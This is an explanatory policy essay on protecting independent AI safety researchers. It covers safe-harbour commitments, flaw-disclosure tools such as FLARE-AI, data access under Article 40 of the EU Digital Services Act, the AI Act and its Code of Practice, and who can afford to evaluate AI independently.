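Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The developer declares their work "authorised" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), waives any conflicting terms of service and gives up claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If somebody else sues a researcher, the developer will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

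A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts it has wrongly suspended. It may not limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt it.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the rules cover, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or using other people's data. They must also keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

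In 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept for themselves the decision about whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their promises to protect good-faith research much less useful to critics. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each of these partners would receive traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social-media data. A developer could still undermine the system by choosing only a few friendly partners, so someone else should help select them.

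A company's promise also cannot prevent a lawsuit by another company or a prosecution. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes the case to the US government for protecting researchers, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

### Which developers have adopted protections

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes in a policy brief that none of the seven developers in the 2024 study offered comprehensive protection. After reading an early draft, OpenAI was the first to act, extending its existing safe harbour for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The boundaries remained unclear, and the word "academic" could exclude journalists and campaign groups.

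HackerOne (2026) launched a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from the company's terms. The company also agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The promise covers safety problems and other unexpected behaviour as well as security flaws. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne makes its money from companies that want outsiders to test their products.

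CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI selects and commissions the members of its testing network. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, with only the minimum steps needed to prove that it exists. That definition suits someone who discovers a leaking database but fits poorly with a study of political bias, which may need thousands of prompts and may never find a vulnerability.

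Bounties are useful, but they mostly reward people for finding the kinds of problems the developer already wants to know about. Google, for example, pays for reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it recognises, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Software companies have had about 30 years to develop coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after the vendor has had time to fix the problem. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes an equivalent. AI needs a broader procedure because some flaws, such as biased answers, are not security holes, and because the same trick may work on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that tag each report, so that a company such as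 Meta could subscribe to all reports about a particular Llama model.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version, a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. The researchers designed it after studying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

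Someone using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal process and shows guidance on contacting the authorities, because merely holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the user enters as few as six required details and up to about 30 in all. The tool then produces a machine-readable file, which the user can keep or send to dozens of developers, databases and security agencies at once.

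This removes a lot of duplicated work, and several recipients have agreed to connect their systems. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster. Many organisations also learn about a weakness through a central channel before anyone has repaired it. More importantly, recipients do not have to act on a report. FLARE-AI does not produce filings for regulators, so a researcher who wants an official response must usually contact the authority separately.

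### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes to this data under Article 40. The regulator handles requests to the many large platforms with EU headquarters in Ireland.

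The easier route gives researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. They apply directly to the platform and do not need to belong to a university. The other route covers internal data and requires official vetting. An applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation, and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
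- show that the data and the time requested are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- publish the results free of charge

A nonprofit that does scientific research can qualify as a "research organisation", but a newspaper usually will not, so this route does not give journalists the access that Hartmann and colleagues want for them.

The vetted procedure opened on 29 October 2025 and works as follows:

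1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. If not, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, either in their own country or in the platform's.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
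5. The researcher receives the data or analyses it in a secure environment.

Researchers can ask for the results of experiments on new features and for records of what users saw, how a recommendation system ranked it, and how moderators treated it. Only regulators can demand that a company explain how its algorithms work. Article 40 therefore gives researchers no clear right to obtain a model's weights or run experiments on the model.

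#### Experience so far

Researchers initially struggled to use their right to access public data, and that right is only effective if regulators are willing to punish companies that ignore it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. The Commission had also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome.

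Vetted access is too new to judge firmly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using it to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. That is encouraging, since a certifier would have no obvious reason to investigate this. But neither the DSA nor its detailed rules define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets, which suit some statistical work but can be useless to someone studying individual conversations. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) calls the access helpful but not a perfect solution.

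Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled.

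Researchers using the public-data route will probably learn less about ChatGPT than about a social network, because ChatGPT conversations are private. A vetted researcher could request more useful data, such as anonymised records of which news sites ChatGPT cites when answering election questions. Each request must concern a systemic risk under the DSA, and it is unclear whether a study of the model's ability to write malware would qualify.

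### What the AI Act and the Code offer

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap for models with systemic risk. Its signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of a model and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise access to the model's raw chains of thought, where available. A developer is exempt if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, and the same exemption applies to the Code's duty to commission evaluations.

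Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The developer may require a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

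These terms are good, and better than the DSA's in one respect, because a researcher can experiment on the model itself. But the developer selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, whereas a public authority vets researchers under Article 40 of the DSA. The protection against retaliation covers only the selected evaluators, not everyone with an account. The AI Act's whistleblower protection does not help other account holders either, because it covers only people who learn of a breach through their work for or with the company.

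### From a finding to a regulator

A researcher who finds a fault can bring it into the formal system in several ways, but in most of them someone else decides whether to act.

| Route | Status | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about an AI system to a national market surveillance authority | Law | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| Complaint to the AI Office about a system it supervises | Law | The Office may use its powers, even before it opens an investigation |
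| Alert from the AI Act's scientific panel about a general-purpose model | Law, but only the panel can issue one | The AI Office may evaluate the model |
| Evidence sent to a notified body | No set procedure | Nothing automatic; the body can suspend or withdraw its certificate |
| Information sent to an IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Bill | The IVO would have seven days to report that new information invalidates a favourable finding |
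| Automatic reassessment after a published finding | Proposal | Depends on the terms of the certificate |

A national authority that receives a complaint about a system supervised by the AI Office can refer it to the Office. The Office must then tell the authority within four months whether it will act, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The researcher who complained has no matching right to an answer.

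The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a researcher who finds before then that a hiring tool rejects older applicants cannot complain that it breaches them. The researcher may do better to go first to an equality body or data protection authority, since older laws already cover discrimination and personal data. Once the requirements apply, an equality body can also use its right to see the provider's documentation.

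Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include measures to correct "observed or reported misuse", so a well-documented report could become evidence against a provider that ignores it. Testers can use photographs of consenting adults, but they have no similar option for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to create in most countries even for a test.

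Findings about general-purpose models are harder to submit to regulators. The Act gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about its developer, but it does not expressly give researchers that right. A researcher has to persuade the scientific panel that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or write to the AI Office, which may not pursue the matter.

If courts apply the reasoning of the PIP breast-implant judgment to AI, a notified body with evidence of a possible fault will have to act on it, even though there is no procedure for submitting such evidence. A clear letter from a researcher could then make it difficult for the body to claim that it had no warning. Researchers should send the provider the same evidence, because the Act requires a provider to correct a high-risk system that it has reason to think does not comply.

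Automatic reassessment is still the most useful missing route for outside researchers' findings to affect certification. A certifier could create it today by writing into its contract that independently reproduced findings reopen an assessment. Serious incidents would do the same under Brundage and colleagues' "live certification".

### Who can evaluate independently

Legal protection does little for researchers who cannot afford to run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026) proposes a framework, called PAAI, for finding out who really controls an evaluation. Power concerns who designs the tests and who controls the computing, data, money and models they depend on. Access concerns the terms on which evaluators get these resources. Adequacy is whether the work is rigorous and suits the local setting, and independence is whether evaluators can publish,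 repeat and continue it without anyone's approval.

The researchers applied these questions to 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Only two were highly independent. A foundation grant paid for one, by Sunbird AI in Uganda. The other, a South African study of language models, used university hardware and some rented computing. African teams that designed their own tests but relied on companies' credits were only partly independent. In two medical studies, researchers outside Africa did all the design and analysis, although African hospitals had supplied the scans for one.

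The same division appeared in three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. Kenya wrote new tests on fraud and phishing for the third, but the reports do not show it running a model in any of the three exercises. They do not show Canada running one either, which suggests that national wealth is only part of the explanation. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the mistakes had little control over the scoring.

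Some of the framework's results follow from its definitions. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. They also count a foundation's grant as money the evaluator controls, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. That is reasonable while the grant lasts, but a foundation can also decline to renew it. Readers cannot tell from the public record whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

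The central point still holds, and it applies outside Africa too, since METR also depended on OpenAI's records and computing credits. Researchers in poorer countries are at a greater disadvantage because they pay for models in dollars and often pay more per useful answer in their own languages. Adan and colleagues want partners in joint tests to get direct access to models, lead at least part of the work, and receive funding for several years. One of the medical studies ran on a single consumer graphics card, so money for staff and institutions may sometimes achieve more than additional computing credits that expire.

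### Misuse, mistakes and privacy

The best argument against open access is that attackers will call themselves researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour depends on conduct, so anyone who causes harm or breaks the disclosure rules loses its protection. This reply works well for lawsuits but is less convincing for account suspensions, because a developer that hesitates to block a suspicious user may give a real attacker several more days of access. Prior approval by a university would help here, because the developer could see who was responsible for each account.

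Uninvited research can also be poor. The researchers need no accreditation, and an alarming result can spread before anyone checks it. Even careful work can be disputed. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, treated Black defendants unfairly, the program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white people. Mathematicians later showed that an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness if the groups reoffend at different rates. Because ProPublica had published its data, others could work out what the disagreement was about.

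Vetting under Article 40 checks a researcher's affiliation, funding and security, not the quality of their statistics, so it would not have settled that dispute. Open data, published methods and a chance for the developer to reply are better remedies. Regulators should also try to reproduce an important finding before they act on it.

Vetting is most useful for protecting privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. Checks on researchers' commercial ties and data security are meant to prevent this kind of misuse, although they cannot stop a determined person from lying.

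Researchers who only send their own prompts to a public model should therefore need no approval, just clear rules and protection if they follow them. Access to users' conversations or to a model without safeguards justifies vetting, preferably by someone other than the developer. But 80 working days is about four months, long enough for a developer to replace the model. For AI, it would be better to approve trusted institutions in advance and let each new project go through a much shorter check.
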